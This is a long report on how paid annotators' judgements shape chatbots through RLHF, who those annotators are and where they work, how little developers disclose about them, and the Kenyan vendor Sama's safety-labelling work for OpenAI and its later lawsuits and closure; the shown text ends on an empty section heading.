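# Where AI training labels are made, and whether annotators' cultures show in chatbots

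## How paid human judgements get into a chatbot

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn most of what they know from text that their developers collect, much of it from the web. They learn how to answer people partly from the judgements of paid workers, who write sample answers, pick the better of two drafts and mark passages as violent or hateful. These workers are also called labelers, raters or data workers, but this report uses "annotators" for them and "vendors" for the companies that recruit and manage them for AI developers. Many annotators live in Kenya, the Philippines, India or Venezuela, and others live in the United States. Most of the work is in English, but the English used in Nairobi or Manila differs from that used in London or California, so people have asked whether annotators' usage and values show in the finished chatbots. Only some kinds of paid work could leave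 such a trace, depending on how the work is used in training.

### From base model to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI used human judgements to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have added a good deal to the process since, but the stages the paper sets out are still the ones to know.

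GPT-3 was a base model, which means OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of a text. Such a model continues documents and has no particular tendency to follow instructions. When the researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments.

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. To post-train GPT-3, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. One example task was the instruction "Write a story about a wise frog", for which an annotator first writes a story. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. After that, the model could produce frog stories on request, some better than others.

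Next the model produces between four and nine frog stories, and an annotator ranks them. Four stories give six pairs and nine give 36, and each pair is a preference label, a judgement that one answer is better than another. OpenAI gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts these scores until the gap between two answers matches the odds that an annotator would choose one over the other:

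P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The annotator picks A 50% of the time when the scores are equal, about 73% when A's score is 1 point higher, and about 95% when it is 3 points higher.

Annotators take no part in the last stage. The assistant produces a story, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI ran this stage on about 31,000 unlabelled customer prompts. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the version that imitated the written examples, but a slight preference among annotators can still grow into a strong habit in the assistant. The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This report also uses the term for methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skip the reward model and train the assistant on the annotators' choices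 themselves.

A small team's judgements had a large effect. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### What each kind of label can pass on

Annotators' English influences a chatbot's most directly through the example answers they write. Training pushes the model to reproduce these answers word by word, including their vocabulary, punctuation and how formally they address a stranger. If annotators write "kindly revert" to mean "please reply", the model is trained to use that phrase too.

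To give a preference label, an annotator chooses among answers that a model has already written, so the label contains none of the annotator's own words. The choice can make a word more common or rarer, but it cannot add one that the model would never have used. It can also pass on the annotator's taste in length, politeness, caution or politics. Someone whose schooling prized formal prose may pick the more formal frog story without noticing why. Because annotators judge whole answers, a word can spread even if none of them liked it, as long as it tends to appear in answers they prefer for some other reason, such as a clear structure.

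Safety labels give annotators even less influence over a chatbot's wording. The annotator reads a passage and records whether it is harmful, and in what way. InstructGPT's contractors ticked boxes for sexual content, violence and the denigration of protected groups, and the researchers used the results to measure their models. Developers can also use such labels to train a filter, a separate program that detects harmful text so that they can block or remove it. Okolo and Tano (2024) recount in *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* that workers in Kenya did this kind of labelling for ChatGPT's filters. A filter can pass on a view of what counts as offensive, and it may make some words rarer if it also removes harmless text. But it writes nothing, and the labels give the chatbot no phrasing to learn from. To argue that Kenyan English reached ChatGPT's prose,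 one would need evidence that Kenyans also wrote or ranked answers.

### From developer to worker

Developers rarely employ annotators directly. In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays a vendor, which pays the workers. Scale AI, for example, worked for Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and paid freelancers through its platform Remotasks, according to *Behind the AI boom an army of workers in digital sweatshops* (2023), a Washington Post investigation republished by The African.

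Some of these chains are longer. For *Where does AI come from?* (2025), Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues surveyed and interviewed data workers in France, Madagascar, Venezuela and several comparison countries. One worker in France checked whether a US technology company's voice assistant had understood its users. The job came through a Chinese platform, which advertised it on a Japanese website and used a Spanish subcontractor for recruiting and a contractor in Italy for daily management.

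Workers at the bottom of the chain either have a desk at an outsourcing firm, often one that also runs call centres, or do piecework at home through an online platform. The mix varies by country. In Madagascar, where home internet is expensive, Tubaro and colleagues found mostly small firms with offices. Across the developing world in general, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), some workers have jobs with companies or call centres, but most work as independent providers on global platforms such as Appen and Clickworker. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) lists 17 firms that do annotation or content moderation in Africa, and at least two of them, Sigma AI and Toloka AI, use African workers without keeping a local office.

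Vendors choose these countries first for language and then for price. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and a person must read English well to rank nine English stories. In autumn 2024 Scale AI advertised for people in South Africa to rank model answers and asked for English at level C1, the second-highest of six levels on the European scale. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* attributes Kenya's rise as a hub to good internet access and widespread English. Because the work travels over the internet, a vendor can buy it wherever fluent people will accept the lowest pay. Tubaro and colleagues argue that pay stays low because many suppliers compete for a handful of powerful buyers. They found that French companies send work to Madagascar, a former French colony where about a quarter of people speak French. English-language work has similarly gone to Kenya, India and the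 Philippines, which were once British or American possessions. People in such places have had generations to develop their own English, which is why chatbots might show traces of it.

Labelling platforms also recruit in rich countries. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who noticed an online advertisement for Outlier, another Scale AI platform, in December 2024. He was about to begin a doctorate in literature.

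Developers usually keep secret which of these people worked on which chatbot, because annotation guidelines reveal what they are trying to build and the data may be sensitive. Tubaro and colleagues found that this need for secrecy is one reason clients turn from open marketplaces to firms, which can offer workers steadier contracts in return for discretion. Confidentiality agreements stop workers who know the client from naming it. Other workers are several companies removed from the developer and may never learn who it is. Job titles can also mislead, since some African annotators have contracts as "customer service representatives".

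Developers could fill the gap but mostly do not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Twelve of its questions concern how a company acquires its data, and one of these covers where the workers are, how the company pays them and what protections they have. The average score across the twelve was 31%. OpenAI got 8%, or one question out of twelve, Anthropic 25%, and Google and Meta 33% each. The scorers were fairly lenient. On several questions in the index, they gave credit to companies that only named the outside party holding the information or pointed to a contract that forbade disclosure.

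### How many annotators there are

There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of annotators. The Conversation's *An AI job boom?* (2026) describes a global workforce that is still growing. Usable figures exist for two countries, but they measure different things.

For the United States, Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates about 200,000 "earning opportunities" in 2024, plus 9,000 full-time jobs. An earning opportunity is roughly a person who earned any money from annotation, with a correction for people who work on several platforms. The economists combined Scale AI's own data with an estimate of the US market's size, $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion (they put the world market at $8.2 billion to $15.1 billion), rather than counting workers directly. Oxford Economics discloses that Scale AI, a vendor with reasons to want its industry to look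 large, commissioned the study. The figure includes people who label medical scans and street scenes for driverless cars as well as those who work on chatbots.

In July 2026 the National Data Administration counted about 140,000 data-labelling workers in China's seven pilot cities, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). The national total must be higher, because the count covers only those cities. In August, 高 (2026) reported in *我国将在32个城市部署第二批数据标注先行先试工作* that the government was extending the pilot to 32 more cities. The new pilots will concentrate on fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and transport, according to Yicai's *国家数据局：探索适配产业实际的词元商业模式* (2026). How many of the 140,000 work on chatbots is unknown.

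Some published figures are much larger, but they are doubtful and should not be added together. NextShark's *Multi-billion-dollar SF start-up Scale AI accused of exploiting Filipino workers* repeats an estimate that more than 2 million Filipinos do "crowdwork" in the AI industry, but crowdwork means online piecework in general, so this is not a count of annotators. The African map's employee counts look implausible. It lists Africashore with 3,047,956 employees, which would be more than Walmart has, and Teleperformance Nigeria with 410,000, close to the worldwide headcount of its parent company.

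The size of a country's annotation workforce is a poor guide to its influence on a particular chatbot. About 40 people supplied the labels for InstructGPT. A hundred thousand others could have been drawing boxes around pedestrians in images at the time without affecting the model's output.

### What an imprint requires

In this report, an "imprint" is a trait that a trained model has because of its annotators' regional norms or language. A chatbot can have one only if four conditions are met.

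1. Annotators from the region worked on that model, and on labels of a kind that could carry the trait. Vendors' own records can be wrong about this. Workers in India and the Philippines buy accounts registered in Europe or the United States, as AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents, and Okolo and Tano describe African workers who hide their location with virtual private networks. Developers also train on text that other models produced, so a habit could arrive second-hand from a model that a different workforce labelled.

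2. The annotators share a norm, and it differs from the norms of the people who use the chatbot. Vendors do treat regional English as something distinct: another Scale AI advertisement from autumn 2024 sought writers who understood the nuances of South African English. But living in one country does not make people agree. InstructGPT's annotators, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to some of them predicted the choices of the rest almost as well as those of its own group (69.6% against 72.4%), which points to tastes common to the whole team and leaves open whether any of those tastes were regional.

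3. The norm affects the labels. Annotators work to instructions, and a client can overrule their instincts. Okolo and Tano give the case of workers who must sort people by race in American categories that make little sense where they live. OpenAI picked its contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, wrote detailed guidelines for them and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Under that much supervision, a label may record the client's norm and not the annotator's.

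4. Training carries the norm into the output. InstructGPT offers a likely example of a habit making this journey, though not a regional one. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they caused this themselves. They had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, the annotators probably favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model picked up the preference. If they are right, the habit passed through the annotators' hands but began in OpenAI's instructions, and someone who saw only the finished chatbot could easily have blamed the annotators.

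## Who labelled the data, according to the developers

A chatbot's developer is best placed to know whether Kenyans or Nigerians worked on it. The most detailed account from any leading developer still seems to be OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which includes a table of annotators' nationalities in an appendix.

### The InstructGPT team

OpenAI wanted annotators who would notice harmful text and handle it sensibly, so Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates from Upwork and Scale AI in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, meaning any likely to stir strong negative feelings, and ranked model answers. The researchers had done both tasks themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers marked these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt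 comfortable judging sensitive speech about. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that covered many demographic groups but could not legally hire on that basis. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement and 6 out of 7, but the researchers applied them loosely and describe the final choice as subjective.

None of these tests assessed anyone's variety of English, but they favoured people whose judgement already resembled that of OpenAI's researchers. That would tend to exclude some regional tastes before the work began, at least in what counts as offensive or as a good answer.

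OpenAI also hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors without screening them, and did not use their labels for training. These annotators agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons, slightly more often than the screened annotators did, so the screening does not seem to have produced an unusually like-minded team. To save money, OpenAI collected a label from only one contractor for most comparisons, so no second label could offset any unusual preferences that person had.

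The nationalities come from a voluntary, anonymous survey, which 19 of the roughly 40 annotators answered. The paper's percentages fit 18 people, so one respondent probably skipped the question. If so, there were four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree.

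The paper describes the team as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. This is accurate only if Bangladesh is counted as part of Southeast Asia, since Americans and Filipinos make up seven of the 18. The description probably comes from the question about ethnicity. Ten respondents chose "Southeast Asian", and the published categories include none for South Asians.

The survey table lists no Kenyans or Nigerians. The only respondent with an African nationality was Zimbabwean, although two respondents described themselves as Black or of African descent. The table gives nationality but not residence, so the Zimbabwean may have been working outside Zimbabwe.

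### Why the survey cannot show where the labels came from

About 22 annotators gave no nationality. In principle, all of them could have been Kenyan, or all Filipino, so the team included somewhere between four and 26 Filipinos (10% to 65%).

If the 18 people surveyed were a random sample of the team of 40, the survey would have had an 8% chance of missing every Kenyan on a team with four, and a 30% chance on a team with two. A large Kenyan or Nigerian contingent therefore looks unlikely, but the survey could easily have missed one or two people.

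But the respondents chose whether to take part. In a satisfaction survey that OpenAI sent out at the same time, all 19 agreed that they were glad to have done the work. Perhaps the whole team felt that way, or perhaps people who were unhappy, overworked or already gone did not reply. The paper does not show whether such people came from the same countries as those who did.

There is a more basic problem, which a perfect response rate would not fix. The survey counts people, while a reward model learns from labels, and some annotators produce far more labels than others. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that four of the 40 annotators were Kenyans who worked full time, while the other 36 dropped in now and then:

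- Each Kenyan ranks the answers to 3,750 prompts, which makes 15,000.
- Each of the others ranks the answers to 500 prompts, which makes 18,000.
- The total is 33,000, about the number of prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data.

The Kenyans are 10% of this team but supply 45% of its rankings. If everyone answered a survey, they would make up 10% of the respondents. If only 18 random people answered, there would be the same 8% chance that none of them were Kenyan, and the chance would be higher if the busiest people had the least time for surveys. The real survey was anonymous, so nobody could match its answers to the labels afterwards.

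Real workloads can be even more uneven than this. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 people the company paid to provoke a model into harmful answers. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, on average some 20 times as many per person as the others. Only 115 of the 324 supplied demographic details, according to a comparison of early projects in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024).

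Preference labels can be just as uneven. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic relied on a core group of around 30 annotators. Roughly half came from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers held the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon awards for a good record. In a typical week, they made 80–85% of the comparisons. They chose to take on more work, and Anthropic paid them by the task, which rewarded speed. Judging by the number of annotators alone would therefore overstate the Upwork workers' share of the comparisons, which was only 15–20%.

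These two Anthropic papers are also the best evidence of where its early annotators lived. The Mechanical Turk workers in the core group were based in the United States. Anthropic's overview of the group does not give a country for the Upwork half, but all 324 workers on the red-teaming project, including 17 from Upwork, were US-based, so the Upwork half probably was too. If the annotators' English influenced this early assistant, that influence should have been mostly American.

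### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Although InstructGPT led to ChatGPT, the InstructGPT survey is a poor guide to ChatGPT's annotators, because OpenAI's teams changed between projects. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI surveyed the annotators who had helped to train a summarising model. Of the 21 who replied, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. In the survey for InstructGPT (2022), only 17% were American, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the two largest groups, in equal numbers. The samples are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but anyone using the 2020 survey to predict the 2022 team would have expected far too many Americans and had little reason to expect so many Bangladeshis.

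OpenAI has not disclosed who was on the later teams that wrote and ranked answers for ChatGPT. They may have included many Kenyans or Nigerians, or none. The InstructGPT table also leaves out most of the people who labelled harmful text for ChatGPT's filters, work that OpenAI bought from Sama, a vendor with offices in Nairobi. It is quite possible that no Kenyan ranked answers for InstructGPT but many labelled abusive text for ChatGPT. Once ChatGPT was public, its users could also rate answers. By January 2024 these users were in 193 countries, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

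The table is therefore fairly good evidence that Kenyans and Nigerians were not a large part of the InstructGPT team. It is weaker evidence about who made most of the team's labels, and almost no evidence about who labelled data for any version of ChatGPT.

### What developers disclose now

Google also published a survey of its raters, in an appendix to *LaMDA* (2022), which describes the dialogue model it later used for the first version of its chatbot Bard. The raters included 116 safety annotators. The appendix covers traits such as age, ethnicity and disability, but gives no breakdown by country. In one part of the project, Google removed identifying details before counting, so people who took part more than once were counted more than once.

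For more recent models, the main source is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores developers on whether they disclose information about the workers, who supplied the data that people wrote or labelled, and what instructions the developer gave them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta scored zero on all three. The index covers their flagship models as of May 2025, but not models released since.

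The four companies withheld the information in different ways. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists "Not disclosed" for all three questions about the model o3. The o3 system card, OpenAI's published description of the model's training and safety tests, mentions only data from "human trainers". OpenAI had tabulated its annotators' nationalities in 2022, but three years later it did not even name a vendor. CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* has the same three entries for Llama 4. The idea that Nigerians labelled data for the older Llama 2 is an inference, which a later section examines.

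Anthropic disclosed a little more about Claude 4. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company gets human-generated data from its own staff and from "a variety of third party data generation vendors", whose names it treats as proprietary. Anthropic says people on outside platforms choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. It publishes wellbeing standards for its vendors but does not give pay rates or countries.

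In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which covers Gemini 2.5, Google says it withholds detailed information about its training data for security reasons, arguing that the information would help attackers to reconstruct or manipulate the data. This is a reasonable argument against naming vendors, since an attacker would learn whom to bribe or hack. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that, say, a quarter of the annotators live in India. Google also points to general guidelines under which workers should earn more than the local living wage, but these do not show where the workers live.

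At least some companies that keep their data labour secret do so by choice. Wan and colleagues report that IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources that go into building a model, including the point for data labour. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and the arguments about chatbots' English are mostly about ChatGPT and its rivals.

Even a full score would not settle those arguments. To earn the point for data labour, a company need only name the countries that are home to at least 25% of the workers from a given source, or state that it does not know. The old InstructGPT appendix is more informative than that standard requires. It reports that Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the people surveyed. If the survey had recorded where people lived, and the answers had matched their nationalities, OpenAI could have met the location requirement without naming any country.

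Searching the company pages for Kenya can also mislead, because Stanford CRFM prints the same made-up example under each company's answer on data labour. In the example, a vendor employs workers in Kenya for 15,000 shillings a month. It shows companies what a good answer looks like, and none of the four developers wrote it.

Across all 100 questions, the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) treats the latest drop as a loss of openness. Part of the drop may come from harder questions, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the previous questions unchanged and made several others stricter. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, and only seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14 a year earlier. The 2023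 edition had already found every company opaque about data labour, so there was less openness to lose on annotators.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish information about their training data. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston lists things they must describe, including the sources and owners of datasets and the number and types of data points. The list does not include where annotators live. Johnston thinks Anthropic's filing was written entirely by AI, judging by its formatting and style.

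## Kenya: safety labels from Sama's Nairobi offices

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's Kenyan annotators comes from a TIME magazine investigation of Sama, a San Francisco vendor with a large office in Nairobi. TIME published it in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's launch. For *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), the journalist Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from OpenAI and Sama, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked for OpenAI. Perrigo found that the Kenyans labelled harmful text so that a filter could learn to detect it, not that they taught ChatGPT to write.

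### The contracts with OpenAI

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. Starting that November, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

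Sama disputes much of what the workers said about their conditions.

| | Perrigo's account, from workers and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

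The most junior workers, whom Sama called agents, made up most of the teams. They earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170), a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, earned the $2 rate only if they met all their targets. Sama would not tell Perrigo which jobs paid close to $3.74. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour.

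OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered premises, benefits, analysts and team leaders.

The dispute over workload affects how much to trust the labels. A worker who labels 250 passages a shift has about two minutes for each, while one who labels 70 has nearly eight. The passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000, and few people could read 1,000 words and make a careful decision in two minutes.

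OpenAI put the value of the partnership at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour, or about 1,300 shifts. At Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, the teams would have produced about 93,000 labels, and at 150 a shift, about 200,000. "Tens of thousands" of passages fits Sama's figure better, but this is only a rough check. Several people may have labelled the same passage, and the workers were describing what Sama expected of them, which may be more than they completed.

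### What the labels trained

GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of billions of words of internet text, and it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. There was too much text to clean by hand, so OpenAI turned to a filter trained on labelled examples of abuse, as Facebook and other social media companies had done.

OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the Kenyan labels contributed to a detector that it eventually built into ChatGPT to catch toxic output before it reached the user. OpenAI said the work also helped it remove toxic material from training data.

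Perrigo does not report that any of the three teams wrote sample answers or ranked drafts, so the investigation is good evidence about safety labels but weak evidence about who influenced ChatGPT's prose.

Other Kenyans may have done so, since some worked through Scale AI's platform Remotasks until it left the country. Even for the filter, Perrigo could not tell whether Sama was the only company supplying labels.

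Loose job titles have added to the confusion between content moderation and data labelling. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) groups together "content moderators" for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT. Facebook moderators decide whether users' posts stay up, whereas Sama's OpenAI teams, working before ChatGPT had any users, labelled examples for a program to learn from.

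### Why the work stopped early

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project that involved collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. According to a billing document that Perrigo reviewed, some of them were classed as "C4", OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, including the text labelling, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

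The companies and the workers explain this differently. Sama said OpenAI sent instructions mentioning illegal categories only after the pilot had begun, and that its East African staff raised concerns. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication and said it had never wanted C4 images or opened the files.

The four employees said their managers gave them a different reason: TIME's exposé, published on 14 February, of the conditions in which Sama's staff moderated Facebook. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The dates fit the workers' account well, but the image pilot took place in the same month, so both may have contributed.

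Most of the workers moved to other projects and lost the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. Sama's managers had presented the decision as protection from dangerous content. One worker recalled telling them that the work was how the team provided for their families.

Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT's launch. In January 2023 it announced that it would give up all language work and content moderation to concentrate on computer vision, which means labelling images and video. But Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford project that rates employers, describes Sama as again supplying data for generative AI and evaluating models. Fairwork does not name the models or say whether the work involved text, so it is unclear whether Sama's staff influenced later versions of ChatGPT.

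### Working in an office

Sama's annotators were employees who worked in an office under a supervisor, unlike people who do piecework through an open platform. Fairwork's assessment describes this arrangement most fully, but it covers Sama in 2024 and 2025, not the OpenAI teams.

The researchers combined public documents, evidence from managers and interviews with 32 workers in Kenya and Uganda. Sama agreed to take part but refused them access to its sites and would not approve a company-wide survey. The researchers found interviewees through unions, workers' groups and a call on social media, which probably attracted people with complaints. Fairwork says the sample is not meant to be representative, and the interviews are better evidence that a practice existed than of how many people it affected.

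New recruits got a training contract of up to ten days, then a fixed-term contract that Sama matched to the length of a client's project. Fixed-term staff had paid leave and private health insurance, though casual staff did not get the same protection. As of October 2025, nobody doing this work had a permanent contract, even after several years. The jobs were more secure than piecework, but only for as long as the client stayed. Between contracts, workers could be "benched", waiting without pay for a renewal that might not come. Several said they worked long hours and did not complain because they feared this.

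Sama supervised workers closely. Software set daily targets from the team's average output, and workers who missed them could receive formal warnings. Supervisors walked the floor, and one man said they even controlled toilet visits. Sama had stopped using screen-monitoring software in 2023, after Fairwork's first assessment.

An office also makes it easier to check labels. On the OpenAI project, quality analysts reviewed the agents' work, and employees could send questions to OpenAI's researchers. A developer using a platform may never speak to its annotators, and often relies on test questions or comparing several people's answers.

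An office can also provide counselling, but workers need time to use it. The four OpenAI annotators said pressure to produce more left them little time for it. OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that one-to-one counselling was on offer, that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. Fairwork later heard that compulsory wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours, and Sama responded by changing its overtime policy to count them as working time. Fairwork's account makes the annotators' earlier complaints more believable, because people with targets to meet have good reason to skip a session that takes up work time or is unpaid.

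Sama's staff worked in an office in Nairobi, so there is little doubt about where these labels were made. This also makes it easier to trace any influence of the annotators' culture on chatbots.

### The promise of impact sourcing

Sama marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company and claimed to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. It was a prominent example of "impact sourcing", the practice of giving outsourced work to people from poor communities to raise their incomes.

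Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, questions two older claims from when the company was called Samasource: that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years, and that it wanted them to move on to something better within two. The fourfold rise does not show how much the job contributed, because many people recruited on very low incomes would earn more four years later anyway. Measuring the job's effect would require following similar people whom Sama did not hire.

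Fairwork had no such comparison group either, but its interviews show that the plan failed for some people. One man had been at Sama since 2021 on a series of fixed-term contracts. Another, who started the same year, had to borrow money to cover his living costs. A worker in Uganda knew colleagues who had no savings after more than ten years of service.

In August 2025 Sama raised its minimum salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. That is 47% more than the basic salary of the agents on the OpenAI project, but about the same as their basic salary and explicit-content bonus combined, which came to about $240. Sama said it based its wages on the Anker method, a widely used way of calculating a living wage. Fairwork objected that Sama had left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants, and withheld the point for a living wage.

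Fairwork assessed Sama in 2023 at the company's invitation. It first gave Sama zero out of ten, then five after Sama produced more evidence and introduced or promised 24 changes. In 2025 Sama scored three, with one point each for paying at least the minimum wage, for safe conditions and for decent contracts. The lower score does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse. Promises helped Sama earn points in 2023, but in 2025 Fairwork counted only what Sama had put into practice, and it could not confirm seven of the 24 changes. A missing point means that the researchers lacked evidence that Sama met a standard, which does not show that Sama broke it.

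### Meta, the lawsuits and the end of Sama

Sama's work for Meta was far larger and lasted much longer than its work for OpenAI. According to *Kenya* (Criddle and Murgia, 2023), Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data for its AI, and Sama took on around 1,500 people. Within two years the Nairobi office was also moderating Facebook posts. Context's *Meta’s main content moderation partner exits in E. Africa* reports that Sama gave up the $3.9 million moderation contract in March 2023 and cut about 200 jobs, but continued to label data for Meta.

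The moderators' complaints led to two main lawsuits. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, brought one. Kiana Monique Arendse, James Agada Mark and 181 others are suing in the other, over events that include the 2023 redundancies. The petitioners accuse Meta and its contractors of human trafficking, unfair dismissal, union busting and poor working conditions. According to BHRRC, which tracks human rights complaints against companies, the petitioners in the second suit also allege that Meta told Majorel, the firm that took over the moderation, not to hire former Sama workers.

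Meta argued that Kenya's employment court had no power over a foreign company and that the moderators were not its employees. A judge rejected the first argument in April 2023. Mediation collapsed that October when the moderators turned down an offer as too low, and in December the court found that Meta was not in contempt for failing to pay them, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023).

In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled against Meta, allowing both cases to proceed in Kenya. Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) reports that Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule on the two petitions on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date. The petitioners considered asking the Chief Justice to speed up the cases. At that point, the courts had not decided whether Meta was responsible for how Sama treated the moderators.

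Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a suit by other former workers for about 120 million shillings each. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former workers want someone held accountable for what they call exploitative conditions. In a separate case against Meta in Kenya, unrelated to labour, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group, the Katiba Institute, allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war. Gathimba's *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026) reported that the case would return to court on 12 November 2026.

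Kenya's workers have also organised. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed what BHRRC calls Africa's first union of content moderators. Fairwork lists several newer grassroots groups, including the Data Labelers Association, and says that many of the people suing Meta and Sama now belong to such groups.

They face a government that wants outsourcing jobs. President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services. When Fairwork published its assessment, parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour abuses, and thirty-five workers from another group, the Africa Tech Workers movement, had challenged the bill in court.

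Sama's remaining work for Meta ended in 2026. That February, Swedish newspapers reported that Sama workers labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses had seen people in intimate situations. Meta ended the contract less than two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the reports led to Meta's decision.

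On 16 April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work there, and that most of the affected staff worked on the cancelled programme. Fairwork had counted just over 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya the year before, so the company was losing roughly a third of them because of one client's decision. Sama planned to continue annotation and model evaluation, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

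It lasted less than seven months. On 9 November 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets. The report is based on a letter to creditors in which the company blamed the lawsuits. The lawsuits may well have been expensive, but the letter is Sama's own account, and losing the Meta contract must have hurt too.

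The closure makes it more important for the former moderators to establish that Meta is liable, because anyone who wins a judgment against Sama alone may have to compete with its other creditors for payment. A week after the news, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter rules on outsourcing. The organisation argues that the present system leaves workers seeking redress from a contractor because they cannot hold the company that benefited from their work to account.

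### Kenyan norms and OpenAI's categories

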